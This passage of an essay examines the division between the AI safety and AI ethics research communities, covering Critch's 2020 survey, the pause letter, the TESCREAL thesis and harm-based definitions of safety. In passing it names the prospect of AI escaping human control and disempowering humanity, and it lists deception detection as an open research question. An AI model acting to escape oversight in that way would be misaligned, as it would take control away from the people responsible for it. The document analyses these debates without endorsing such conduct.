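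Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were widening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". The article gives no evidence for this, and according to Krueger, the first people to widen the term feared extinction themselves. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that anyone had widened it. She told Albergotti that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British institute was trying to narrow the definition.

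Critch would keep "AI safety" as a broad aim around which people can form alliances, and use "existential safety" for the narrower aim. This proposal doesn't depend on who used the word "safety" first, and it addresses the complaint about dilution without requiring a new field. Krueger does not think the confusion over "safety" has done too much damage. He worries more about "alignment", because each confusion he lists makes the situation seem better than it is.

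### Accidents and catastrophes

People who want safety to be a separate field often conflate two reasons for this. Some would set accidents apart because preventing them takes special methods, and others would set catastrophes apart because of their scale.

If an office robot breaks a window while cleaning, that is an accident in the 2016 paper's sense, but a trivial one. If terrorists train a model to design a pathogen and the pathogen kills millions of people, that is a catastrophe but not an accident, because the model did what they trained it to do. A field defined by methods would include the robot and leave out the pathogen, and a field defined by scale would do the reverse.

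An AI system that escaped human control and disempowered humanity would belong in both fields, which may be why the difference is easy to miss. Christiano applied both tests in *AI alignment topics*, a description of research he wanted to fund. He asked for work on existential risk from AI's "irreversible unintended effects" and excluded short-term problems and cases where AI interacts with other dangerous technologies, which rules out both the robot and the pathogen.

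There are also two arguments for separation. One is that preventing loss of control needs special methods. Researchers can develop some of these methods on harmless robots, so this argument doesn't depend on how large a disaster could be. The other is that safety should be separate because of the scale of the possible harm. On that basis, the field also has to include engineered pandemics, which call for laboratory controls and police work as well as machine learning.

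Critch thinks concern with scale also leads into ethics. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says "safety" usually refers to acute harms, such as a car crash, that happen at one place and time. Humanity could also destroy itself over many years through the combined actions of many parties, as with pollution, and people usually call the principles for preventing that "ethics".

In a hypothetical example, a hundred companies use AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Each company can cut a corner that earns it 5 units but costs every company, itself included, 0.1. Whatever the others do, a company that cuts the corner gains 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If all of them do it, each ends up with 5 − (100 × 0.1) = −5. Every company is then worse off, even though every system is aligned with its owner. Critch considers failures of this kind the most likely route to extinction.

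### Critch's survey

Critch (2020) applies this view to ten areas of existing research in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. He gives each area a score out of 10 for how much new contributions would help with this, and further scores for neglect, meaning how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks necessary. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". Seven of the ten areas appear below.

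| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
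| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Critch scores accountability and fairness, two of the central subjects of FAccT, higher than side effects and robustness, which were on the 2016 list of accident problems. He points out that a drug company needs certification and outside audits before it can develop a virus, whereas a technology company could develop any algorithm it liked in private. He hopes that researchers who study accountable software will come to want accountable companies. He argues for fairness partly on the grounds that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say.

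The low score for robustness rests on Critch's assumption that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. Better methods would then bring the release forward without making the released product any safer. Christiano replied in the comments that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If so, better methods would lead them to release more reliable, if somewhat slower, products. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither cited data on how companies decide.

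If Critch is right, people who want to prevent extinction should leave much of ordinary product safety to industry and work on something else. But if Christiano is right, ordinary product safety also helps prevent extinction, and there is less reason to keep the two apart.

The survey only partly supports keeping safety a separate field. Critch wants existential safety to be a distinct goal, but he would pursue it largely through subjects that ethics researchers already study. He adds that most fairness research so far was not done with existential safety in mind. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, doubted that accountability is good by default, since established companies can capture a regulator and use its rules against new competitors.

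### Stakes and neglect in 2026

The argument from stakes is that even a small chance of catastrophe implies a large expected loss. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. If the chance of extinction were 5%, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 400 million lives. At 1%, it would be 80 million. These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be large overestimates for the expected loss to be small.

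A large expected loss is a reason to spend money, but the money need not go to a separate field. Albergotti offers an argument for separation. He asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, and he argues that no one organisation could do all of that. His comparison is a good argument for specialists, but a single agency can employ several kinds of them.

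80,000 Hours also claims that work on loss of control is neglected. If this simply means that hardly anyone works on the problem, it is no longer true. Krueger told Transformer that most academics had considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Governments have set up institutes, and AI companies do much of the research themselves.

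Supporters of this view can reply that company research has limits. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to approve.

Critch had already given a better reply in 2020, based on what companies have reason to ignore. He expected them to remember that products must be robust and do what customers want, but to neglect problems that are both hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems with different owners in different countries to cooperate. He compared these problems to a medical bill that arrives because the doctor, the insurer and the call centre each left the checking to someone else. He also predicted that interpretability would become less neglected as companies came to need it, and the surge of interest described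 in Transformer suggests he was right.

On this version of the argument, existential safety as a whole is no longer neglected, but particular problems are, and some of the most neglected are closer to governance than to alignment. A weakness of Critch's measure is that it compares progress with need, so anyone who thinks the need is enormous will find the work neglected however many people do it. Supporters still have to show that the next researcher would achieve more here than elsewhere.

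### Whether a separate problem needs a separate community

Casper, a researcher at MIT, argues in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that researchers who fear extinction from AI lose useful lessons and allies when they keep to themselves. For instance, making self-driving cars safe would require better ways to detect anomalies, and laws against discriminatory AI could create a legal system that also slows the release of more dangerous AI. Casper thinks that dismissing near-term work causes more backlash than the inoffensive models that worried Christiano.

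One commenter replied that some questions would be hard to study without a distinct field because they concern systems that do not exist yet. The commenter's examples were the theory of ideal agents, the detection of deception, and systems that learn a different goal from the one they were trained on. Casper did not disagree. He had used "separate" to mean that the fields share nothing, and he was glad that a community existed to work on its own problems.

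A close community also works fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". But speed does not fully explain the community's distance from other researchers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. Some had nothing to do with the nature of the problem they study, such as "We don't know how to write ML papers" and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

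Supporters of a distinct field also disagree about how to treat people who work on AI ethics. Another commenter on Casper's post suggested that existential safety researchers distance themselves from people who work on bias, whom many AI developers regard as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, with AI developers as the audience. Critch advised the opposite in his Future of Life Institute interview. He said that computer scientists were only just learning to discuss the harm their work might do, and that getting angry with them for caring about unfair loans would slow that down.

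## The case that the division protects powerful interests

Many AI ethics researchers argue that AI systems are already harming identifiable people, and that talk of a future superintelligence flatters the companies building those systems and shifts responsibility away from them. They reject the view that the two fields simply specialised in different dangers. They say that once governments and funders came to prefer the word "safety", authority and money went to people who feared extinction instead of to the researchers who had documented the existing harms.

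### Harms on record

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) credits a few landmark studies with showing how urgent the subject was. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help, because it used spending on patients' treatment as a measure of how ill they were. In both cases the researchers could identify the faulty systems and the people they disadvantaged, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence.

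People who fear extinction usually answer that it would be far worse than other harms. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer in 2023 that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, Silva (2026) replies that somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's idea that the modern West treats the well-off white man as if he were humanity in general. Silva argues that safety researchers classify the present effects of anti-Black racism as bias, even though that racism was used to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely.

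This argument is harder to apply to extinction, which would kill everyone however it was classified. It applies better to lesser catastrophes such as cyberattacks, where someone has judged that damage to computer networks belongs on the list and discrimination does not. Silva also makes the other side sound more dismissive than it is. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". In Häggström's longer quotation, the same sentence adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

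### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. With the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the language models that Google and its rivals were making ever larger. The title reflects their view that such a model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them. The paper warned about the environmental impact of these models and the biases they absorb from their training text. It also warned that systems built to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms" (quoted in Willison 2023), so its warnings were not limited to small or familiar problems.

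Google's managers objected to the paper before it came out, and Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes Gebru's case as perhaps the best known of several in which companies fired people who led their ethics work. It also mentions Microsoft, which laid off one of its ethics teams and said individual staff had moved into product teams.

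Critics see Gebru and Mitchell's departures from Google as what happens to people who document harm inside a company that profits from it. The departures are weaker evidence that safety displaced ethics, because they came about two years before extinction was regularly in the news, and the dispute was over criticism of a product, not superintelligence. Safety researchers have met similar pressure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions whistleblowers at OpenAI who complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that the company's staff agreements stopped them from warning regulators about safety risks.

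### The pause letter and the reply

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the institute counted more than 30,000 signatories by September.

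The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence. Its four authors replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

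She also said that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk started his own AI company in 2023, and a latecomer could gain from a pause that held back the leaders. This may explain why Musk signed, but it does not explain why Bengio, a university professor, and thousands of others did.

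Two months after the pause letter, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called this statement "openly regulatory interference". Her suspicion fits the statement better than the pause letter. Altman and Hassabis did not sign the letter, which asked the leading labs to give something up, but they did sign the statement, which made no specific request.

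### Whether fear of superintelligence serves the companies

When a company warns that its product may one day overpower humanity, it is also telling investors that the product is powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that such warnings redirect attention and resources, and help justify leaving control of the technology to a few people. It borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones.

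The critics' other complaint is that firms can escape blame for the harm their software does. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 analysis to explain how responsibility for software gets obscured. Many people contribute to a program, so no one person seems to have caused the harm. The licence denies liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer because it is the nearest cause. A firm whose hiring model turns away every woman can use all four excuses, and talk of machines with goals of their own makes blaming the computer more plausible.

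Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, set out the "distraction argument" formally and reject most of it. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians focus their laws on existential risk. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear of existential risk. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right.

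They also point out that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is inexact because an AI company can present danger as proof that its product is powerful, which a cigarette company could not do with lung cancer. An AI company can also exaggerate a distant danger while minimising a present one. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a company could cause some distraction if it spoke only of future systems and openly played down current harms. Experiments so far have not found that warnings of catastrophe reduce the public's concern about present harms, but they do not measure what companies and legislators do.

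Many people who fear catastrophe also oppose the companies. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction, helped to draft the Californian bill, which would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable. The critics' best answer is that even a sincere warning can be useful to a company. To support that claim, they would have to show what effects the warnings have. To show that people raise the alarm in order to distract, which Häggström calls a conspiracy theory, they would also need evidence of motives.

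Häggström expected both camps to be telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He adds that the critics seldom explain why they think existential risk is unreal. Meredith Whittaker, for instance, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A critic could answer that a camp that already has the attention has little need to silence the other, and that people who predict an unprecedented event should carry the burden of proof.

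Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide the closer examination that Häggström found lacking. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. Many of the papers tied the danger to consciousness or self-awareness, which outsiders cannot observe, and few considered who owns the infrastructure or how politics would affect the outcome. These findings count against the papers more than against the danger itself, because Häggström's argument depends only on a capable machine with the wrong goal, conscious or not. The review also left out blogs and books, where Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

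Bender still regards chatbots as an illusion produced by the manipulation of words, and in 2025 she and Alex Hanna called AI a "con". Models have become far more capable since she co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", which makes warnings about powerful AI harder to dismiss as advertising. Her point about responsibility still holds, because a capable system can obscure the people responsible for it just as well as a poor one can.

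### Whether there was ever one field to split

Journalists often call the dispute a schism. Bender objects to the word because, she says, there was never a single community to split. In her view, people who worry about machines going rogue share a starting point with the people trying to build those machines, while people who study present harms have a different one.

Her 2026 article describes some of that other history, through work that did not begin from a forecast of superintelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned in 1976 against giving computers tasks that demand wisdom. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that online ads suggesting a criminal record appeared more often beside names associated with Black Americans. Safiya Noble described how a Google search for "Black girls" returned links to pornography.

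But AI ethics also had other roots. Public Seminar (2024) traces it partly to robot ethics and to machine ethics, the field Yampolskiy attacked in 2013. Some of this early work asked whether a sufficiently capable computer should have rights, so these writers and the safety writers were at least arguing about the same kind of machine.

The 2015 open letter's programme was broad, but it had no heading for discrimination, the subject Sweeney and Noble worked on, and that omission supports Bender. She seems to be right about the researchers who documented discrimination and the writers who feared superintelligence, because they had no common organisation to leave. She is less clearly right about everyone else, since the founders of AIES invited papers on both subjects in 2018. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write of "two overlapping communities", a description that does not imply the two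 began as one.

Calling the division a "split" suggests that researchers might repair it by returning to what the fields once shared. But if the fields were never one, cooperation requires each side to give the other a reason to join.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the eugenics movement of the twentieth century gave rise to the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what human minds can do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became such a dominant goal.

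TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that expect technology to transform or surpass humanity. Rationalism here means a community founded by Yudkowsky whose members try to reason better. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the acronym arose because Nick Bostrom alone had ties to several of these movements, and listing them again for every person in the paper was unmanageable.

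Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenicists, who ranked people by supposedly inherited intelligence and wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving humanity but expected technology to do it. In Gebru and Torres's account, later movements shared members, institutions and ideas with the transhumanists, and some of those members went on to found or fund the organisations now pursuing AGI. They conclude that the eugenicists' ranking of people by intelligence survives in that pursuit. They also connect the promise of utopia with the fear of extinction, since a machine able to create paradise could also destroy everyone. In their view, both the hope and the fear give believers a reason to build it before somebody else does.

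Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label describes a real set of shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it would cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future. But people who share these assumptions can disagree about what follows from them, and Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. This kind of grouping can mislead. For example, Bareis and colleagues say that Andreessen's political ties helped to bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, although he is one of the best-known opponents of slowing AI down.

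A belief's origins don't settle whether it is true. What eugenicists thought has no bearing on whether engineers can control a very capable machine. Hinton came to fear AI after a career spent on neural networks, and Steve Wozniak, who signed the pause letter, is known for co-founding Apple. Neither man's concern depends on effective altruism. Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism either, since even a small chance of it implies a large expected loss for someone who counts only people alive today. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years.

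The critics can answer that they are explaining a goal, and that people's history affects which goals they take for granted. Globaia summarizes the paper's claim as one about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, not the beliefs of everyone near them. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives an example of an inherited value. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity, so a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology could count as a catastrophe. Anyone who adopts that definition accepts a view of what humanity is for. But people can drop the part about technological maturity and still fear extinction, as Swoboda and colleagues do when they limit the term to extinction.

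Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on the history, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but not one meant to do everything, because nobody can say what correct behaviour would be in every case. They therefore want researchers to build systems with defined uses. Krueger, who fears extinction, has much the same doubt about testing. The two sides can be even closer on policy. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes well beyond the six months in the pause letter.

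Some writers still support the thesis. Bender adopts it in her 2026 article, and Silva uses it to argue that safety researchers' neglect of racism is no accident. Quinn's *Disabling Intelligences* (2026) reviews a new book by Rua Williams on AI and the legacies of eugenics. In September 2026, McQue's guide to the factions in the AI debate pictured Gebru alongside Hinton and the head of the AI company Anthropic.

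### Chen's warning about the safety banner

In November 2023, during the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many critics of the extinction debate welcomed this, but Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, objected to the word "safety" itself, however broadly it was defined, in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023).

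He relies on a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". This implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers turned to making the police more professional. They could object to how officials searched, arrested and imprisoned people, but hardly to how many they imprisoned. Murakawa argues that this helped build the prison system that followed.

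Chen fears the same for AI. If the government promises safe AI, campaigners may be able to demand only better audits and risk reports, while the surveillance and weak labour protections that make AI profitable go unchallenged. In the hiring case, an auditor could certify that the model now selects men and women at equal rates. The auditor would not consider whether a machine should screen applicants at all, or what else the company does with their data.

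A historical parallel is not proof, and American prisons grew for many reasons besides Truman's choice of words. Chen's objection also applies beyond safety. "Stochastic Parrots" asked for transparency and accountability, which in practice usually require reports, standards and auditors too. Chen does not oppose such work and credits the people doing it with reducing bias and protecting privacy, but he worries that it will become all that critics can ask for.

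The safety rules that AI companies have since written for themselves often leave out discrimination. According to Silva, these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set thresholds at which the company must act. Most have no threshold for a model that disadvantages Black people in housing or employment, though the law may still forbid it. In NVIDIA's framework, however, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an ethics committee. Safety measures can also cause harm. Silva cites several studies in which filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, and notes that the researchers presented this as a problem of ethics rather than safety.

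Chen and Silva therefore make nearly opposite complaints about the word "safety". Silva objects that companies and researchers leave racial harm out of it, and by that argument NVIDIA's rule is at least a step in the right direction. Chen's argument is a reason to distrust even that rule, because the company would still decide what to build and whose data to use.

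## The case for one field defined by harm

Silva complains that safety researchers leave racial harm out of their field. One remedy is to define the field so that it includes such harm. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems, regardless of the harm's size or timing or the researcher's method. Under this definition, a study of biased hiring is as much a part of AI safety as a study of machines that resist being switched off.

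### Three definitions and two tests

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this harm-based definition if asked, but complain that researchers often use a narrower one. Some use a catastrophe-based definition, on which the field deals only or mainly with disasters that future systems might cause. For example, the stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is the risk that misaligned AI poses to civilisation. Others use an engineering-based definition, which makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers list the ways a system could do harm, estimate how likely each one is and try to reduce the total risk. On this definition, a project counts as AI safety only if it uses such methods.

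The evidence for these habits consists of quotations from papers and mission statements, so it doesn't show how common the habits are. One quotation, from Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, is also ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take his phrase "AGI safety" as another name for the whole field, but he may have meant only a branch of it.

They then ask which definition would be best, regardless of how people use the term now, and set two tests. A good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and adopting it should help reduce the harm that AI causes.

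The explanation test matters because it isn't obvious why a philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would seek power shares a field with an engineer who writes software to detect unusual inputs. Under the harm-based definition, they share a field because both are trying to prevent harm from AI. The catastrophe-based definition explains this less well, since most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. The engineering-based definition would exclude the philosopher and anyone who proposes licences for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

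This is a good argument against the two rivals, but a weaker one for a single discipline. Fire engineers, seismologists and toxicologists who study lead paint all try to reduce harm from buildings, but nobody thinks they need to form one field. Most safety papers also don't discuss harm to people. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and found that 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But Silva instructed the model to classify research on "harms AI systems cause to people and groups" as ethics, so the sorting produced part of that gap.

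To apply the test of harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, people choose projects purely by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians choose their expert advisers on the same basis. The second works only on catastrophes from future systems, and the third uses only engineering methods. The first community should do best, because each of the others must sometimes pass over a better project that lies outside its limits.

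That conclusion is nearly true by definition. The best item in a collection is at least as good as the best item in any part of it, so the same argument would count against every specialised field. The argument also assumes that the unrestricted community can tell which projects are best. Researchers have to guess, and they may guess better about a narrow subject they know well.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more practical arguments avoid this weakness. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model, but only one writes that the result will help with future systems. Only that team has done safety research under the catastrophe-based definition, though both have learned the same thing. Mostly teams that already fear a catastrophe will write this, so the definition favors researchers with that belief. It may also let companies advertise a commitment to safety while resisting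 effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues. They also want AI companies to give up separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider applicants who never mention catastrophe.

### What would stay outside safety

Even this definition would not cover all of AI ethics. Retraining the hiring model that rejected every qualified woman would be safety work because it prevents further harm, but compensating the women already rejected would not, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat justice for those harmed as a separate goal. They would also exclude work on explaining the decision to a rejected applicant if it is done because she is owed an explanation and not to improve the model. Whether a company should have such power over people's careers is a question of legitimacy, which they think fits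 poorly into the language of harm reduction. Research on how AI could help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation, is also excluded.

A project can belong to more than one field, so an audit of the hiring model might count as both safety and ethics. But Chen's worry about the word "safety" still partly applies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that people can ask whether a machine should screen applicants at all, though they assign that question to another field. If money and authority go to work called "safety", that other field will have less of both.

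### The route through accident research

Researchers who treat AI as a sociotechnical system reach a similar conclusion from the study of accidents. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. One of her main lessons is that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system, and that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each. Highly accurate face recognition is dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines can use them safely because pilots have live measurements and know how to respond to a sudden change. The 2026 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* concludes that alignment is not enough for safety,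 because the makers' intention may be harmful.

On this view, safety is a property of the whole system of software, operators, managers and rules, so nobody can certify a model as safe by itself. Leveson holds that whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a means of acting, a means of observing the results and an accurate picture of how the process works. Dobbe applies these conditions to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. The authorities had the means to act, but they relied on improper data, had no picture of what a false accusation would do to a household, and had set no limits to prevent one. The same investigation could support both an ethics researcher's finding of discrimination and a safety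 engineer's finding of a failure of control.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that researchers were already citing years earlier, compared three of the accident categories from 2016 with real cases. For unsafe exploration, they chose cars that companies were still improving on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The person meant to supervise the car had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on such operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had not distinguished the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot, but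 investigators found that he had relied on it too much and that Tesla's design allowed him to. The 2016 category focuses on how a system learns, so it does little to explain why people failed to use the safeguards that existed in both cases.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a class action over the exposure of customers' viewing records. Unlike the owner of a robot that breaks a vase, Netflix stood to gain from the practice that did the damage. It cancelled a contest after the lawsuit, but Raji and Dobbe doubt it would have done so without American law's unusually strong protection of video records. They also point to harm that penalising a robot's behaviour could not prevent, because it happens before a model does anything. One example is the poor pay of people who label disturbing images.

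Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight, the problem of a goal that is impractical to check often, with a cancer centre in Texas that had invested $62 million in a version of IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept patients' records from the system, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The project closed without any doctor trusting it with real patients. The 2016 paper looked for ways to train a system with little feedback, whereas Raji and Dobbe ask whether machine learning suited the task in the first place. They note that Watson did better with genetic data, which is structured and consistent.

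Two researchers picked these cases to fit the categories, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often accidents have organisational causes. The crashes also remain accidents by the 2016 definition, since nobody intended them. But an engineer who looked only at the algorithm's design would have missed the causes that the crash investigators stressed.

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson brought the sociotechnical argument to a wider audience in *Science*. Their article opens by observing that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems, according to the extract in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*. Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on the largest models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind such spending was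 inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. The dangers they said safe AI must avoid included risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) lists their article alongside advice from a US government committee that the new AI Safety Institute should treat safety as "an expansive field". In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting where safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

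*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turned the approach into a plan for testing each risk at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, testers would first measure how often a model produces false statements. They would then study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the model and whether the product labels its output. Finally, they would look for effects on public trust, which depend partly on whether a society has good fact-checkers. A model that makes many errors might therefore do little damage in some settings and a lot in others.

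Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing tests and found that most assessed only capability, and that 75% looked only at text. Even where there were many tests, they were narrow. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% covered the link between occupations and just two genders. Weidinger and colleagues thought their framework could coordinate the safety and ethics communities, because the same systems now posed the risks that each community had studied separately.

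Harding and Kirk-Giannini welcome the integration but classify this proposal as engineering-based, because it unites the fields through a method. The difference between this approach and a harm-based one matters in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), where Kroll, Smart and colleagues draw lessons from disasters such as the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). Boeing had told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that the company didn't explain to pilots. Kroll and colleagues conclude that risk arises from how parts interact in real systems, and they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical inventions. Their unified field would therefore exclude much research on loss of control, which the harm-based definition includes. One of their own examples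 makes this exclusion look too strict. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, some of the people working on it knew that its seals might fail and warned of a disaster that had not yet happened.

### How far the word has stretched

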